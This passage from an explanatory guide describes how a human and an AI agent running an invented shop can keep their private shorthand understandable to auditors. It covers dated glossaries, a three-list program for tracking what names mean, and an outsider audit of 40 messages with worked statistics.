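| Term | Meaning | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Cold order | No change for 90 days and no open complaint | 2 March to 19 April |
| Cold order | No change for 60 days and no open complaint | From 20 April |
| Open complaint | Any complaint that the shop hasn't resolved, even if it has replied | From 2 March |

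When the partners replace an entry, they should keep the old one, because an auditor who reads a message from March needs the rule that applied then. Each entry should also link to the conversation in which the partners agreed on it.

Entries become outdated when the partners change a rule in conversation and forget to update the glossary. The agent can compare each day's messages with the entries and ask about any that no longer seem to fit. A definition that never matched what the partners did is harder to catch. In the shop, the agent treated a complaint as closed once somebody had replied, so the third entry would have been wrong about the agent from the start. Someone outside the pair should apply the written definition to ten orders that the agent archived and ten that it left alone, then check whether the results match what the agent did, because rereading the glossary won't reveal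 this kind of error.

A glossary can also grow so long that nobody reads it. If half of a team's labels appear only once, as in the discharge letters, replacing those labels with ordinary words makes more sense than defining them.

Anyone who has to rely on a message should be able to ask for it in full. An auditor could also ask the developer and the agent separately what "usual" meant, as is done in bridge, before either sees the other's answer. Different answers would show that the two never had an agreement. Matching answers are weaker evidence that they did, since both may be guesses from the log. The agent should therefore point to the message where they agreed on the meaning, or say that it can't find one.

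AI systems sometimes expand a term wrongly. Harshe and colleagues cite an AI scribe that expanded "Sciton BBL", a light treatment for facial skin, to "Sciton Brazilian Butt Lift". A reader might catch that error, but a wrong expansion that suits the context would look correct. People also ask only about terms they know they don't understand. Before payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, the agent should restate the instruction in full without waiting for a question: "You want me to pay all 40 refunds, including one of $9,000?"

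Partners shouldn't give an ordinary word a private meaning in records that others will rely on, such as approvals and reports to a manager. The shop's agent should write "the amount matched the order" instead of "checked". If the pair wants something shorter, "amount-matched" is better than "checked" because a manager who doesn't know the term will probably ask what it means. Partners can keep their private words in everyday chat as long as the agent replaces them when it writes a record.

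The hospitals' experience suggests that people will often break this rule. The rule also covers only the words that somebody has noticed, and the partners are the least likely to notice them. An outsider who reads a few reports each month and explains them back to the team would find more of these words.

A handover note should make sense to someone new to the work. It should list what the team has finished, what remains, who approved which decisions, and what went wrong, all without private terms. It should also link to the full record in its original order, since Boyce and colleagues' readers understood more when they followed a game from the beginning. KC and Budathoki found that fixed headings don't guarantee a good note.

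The writer of a note is a poor judge of whether others can understand it, because it is hard to notice what you no longer need explained. The team can test the note by giving it to someone outside the project and asking them to carry out the next step. An easier first test is to give it to a new session of the model without its saved memory, but this can't replace a human reader when a person may have to take over the work.

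### A program that tracks what names mean

Part of the glossary could be automatic. Joseph Bingham, in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, describes a program that plays the matcher in the tangram game and keeps a record of names that people can inspect. The record has three parts:

- Γ holds the names whose meaning the program has settled.
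- Ξ holds the names that could still refer to more than one figure.
- Ω holds the meanings that the program has ruled out.

After each description, the program lists the figures that seem to fit. If there are several, it stores them in Ξ as possible meanings of the name, and later descriptions can narrow them down. If there is only one, it moves the name to Γ and notes in Ω that the name doesn't mean any other figure. If there are none, it rules the name out for every figure.

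One of Bingham's examples has four tangrams. The description "lady facing right diamond head" fits figures A and C, so both go into Ξ. The director then says "pointy feet", which fits only A, and the program selects A.

The shop could use the same three lists for its own terms:

| List | Entry |
|---|---|
| Settled | A "cold order" has not changed for 60 days and has no open complaint |
| Still open | "Usual" means either "pay every refund" or "ask before paying more than $5,000" |
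| Ruled out | "Checked" does not mean that the customer was entitled to the refund |

An ordinary glossary lists only settled terms. The auditor would have learned more from the second row, which shows that the agent had two possible meanings for "usual" when it paid the $9,000.

Bingham tested the program only on recorded games, not with live partners. The program searched the web for images that matched the description and compared them with the tangrams to find which figures fit. It picked the right figure from a director's first message 41.7% of the time, but some of the images were copies of the tangrams, and accuracy fell to 29.2% when Bingham removed the likely copies. People get about 77% to 80% right. A current model could probably match descriptions to figures much better, and the three lists would work with any matching method.

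The rules for updating the lists are a bigger obstacle. The program never removes a name from Γ, so a wrong guess becomes permanent. It also only listens, so it can't ask the director whether an entry is right. In the same example, the director's opening description, "zig zag with square on top", fits all four figures. The program treats this as a failure and rules the name out for all of them, although the director was presumably describing one. Anyone who later relied on the record would conclude that the phrase had no meaning.

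A team would therefore need to change the program so that it checks with a person before settling a term, records the date, and allows corrections. Even then, the lists would show how the program interprets a term, which may differ from what the person means by it. They would still help an auditor, who otherwise has to guess both meanings.

### How to audit a team's messages

A team can find out whether its rules are working by testing an outsider on real messages. In this invented example, the shop does so in the first and eighth weeks of a project:

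1. Someone outside the pair picks 40 of the week's messages at random.
2. The sender of each message states what it was meant to make the other partner do. For messages from the agent, the statement should come from the session that wrote them, if it is still available.
3. The person running the audit adds three other plausible actions. One of them should follow from the ordinary meaning of the words, such as archiving every old order.
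4. The partner who received the message chooses among the four actions, and so does an outsider. The outsider also says how sure they are.
5. In week 8, the outsider answers again with the glossary, and learns the right answers only afterwards.

The results are:

| | Partners | Outsider | Outsider with glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 38 of 40 (95%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | Not tested |
| Week 8 | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |

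The partners understand each other slightly better than before, so they have no reason to suspect a problem. But the gap between their score and the outsider's, which measures opacity, has grown from 5 percentage points to 42.5. Because the outsider had only four actions to choose from, the correction for lucky guesses used in the tangram experiments lowers the outsider's score from 55% to 40%.

The glossary closes about 65% of the gap:

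(82.5 − 55) ÷ (97.5 − 55) = 27.5 ÷ 42.5 = 0.65.

Forty messages are a small sample. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) = 0.154,

or about 15 points either way. The outsider would probably have understood between 40% and 70% of all the week's messages. The fall from 90% to 55% is still too large to blame on the choice of messages, because the margin for that difference is about 18 points. To halve the margin on the 55%, the team would need 160 messages. A larger sample wouldn't help if this outsider happened to be an unusually good or bad reader, so it would be better to recruit two or three.

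The glossary already helps a great deal, so the team should give it to everyone who reads its records and then look at the seven messages the outsider still got wrong. Suppose three contain terms with no entry, two use "cold" in a way the entry doesn't cover, and two refer to "the Tuesday problem", which nobody outside the pair remembers. The team can add the missing terms and find out whether the definition of "cold" or the agent's use of it is wrong. An entry for "the Tuesday problem" would have to tell the whole story to be much help, so the partners should describe what happened instead of using the name.

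The partners should first review the wrong answers that the outsider felt sure about, even if the glossary corrected them, because a manager who is sure what "checked" means won't look it up. The partners should replace such words in their reports, and write approvals and deletions in full until the next audit.

The team could repeat the test two weeks later with 40 new messages and a new outsider, because the first outsider will have learned some of the shorthand. Scores will be misleading if the partners write more carefully when they expect an audit, so the sample should come from days they didn't know about in advance. A random sample may also miss the few messages that could do the most damage, so the outsider should read every message that approved a refund above $5,000, whatever their score on the 40.
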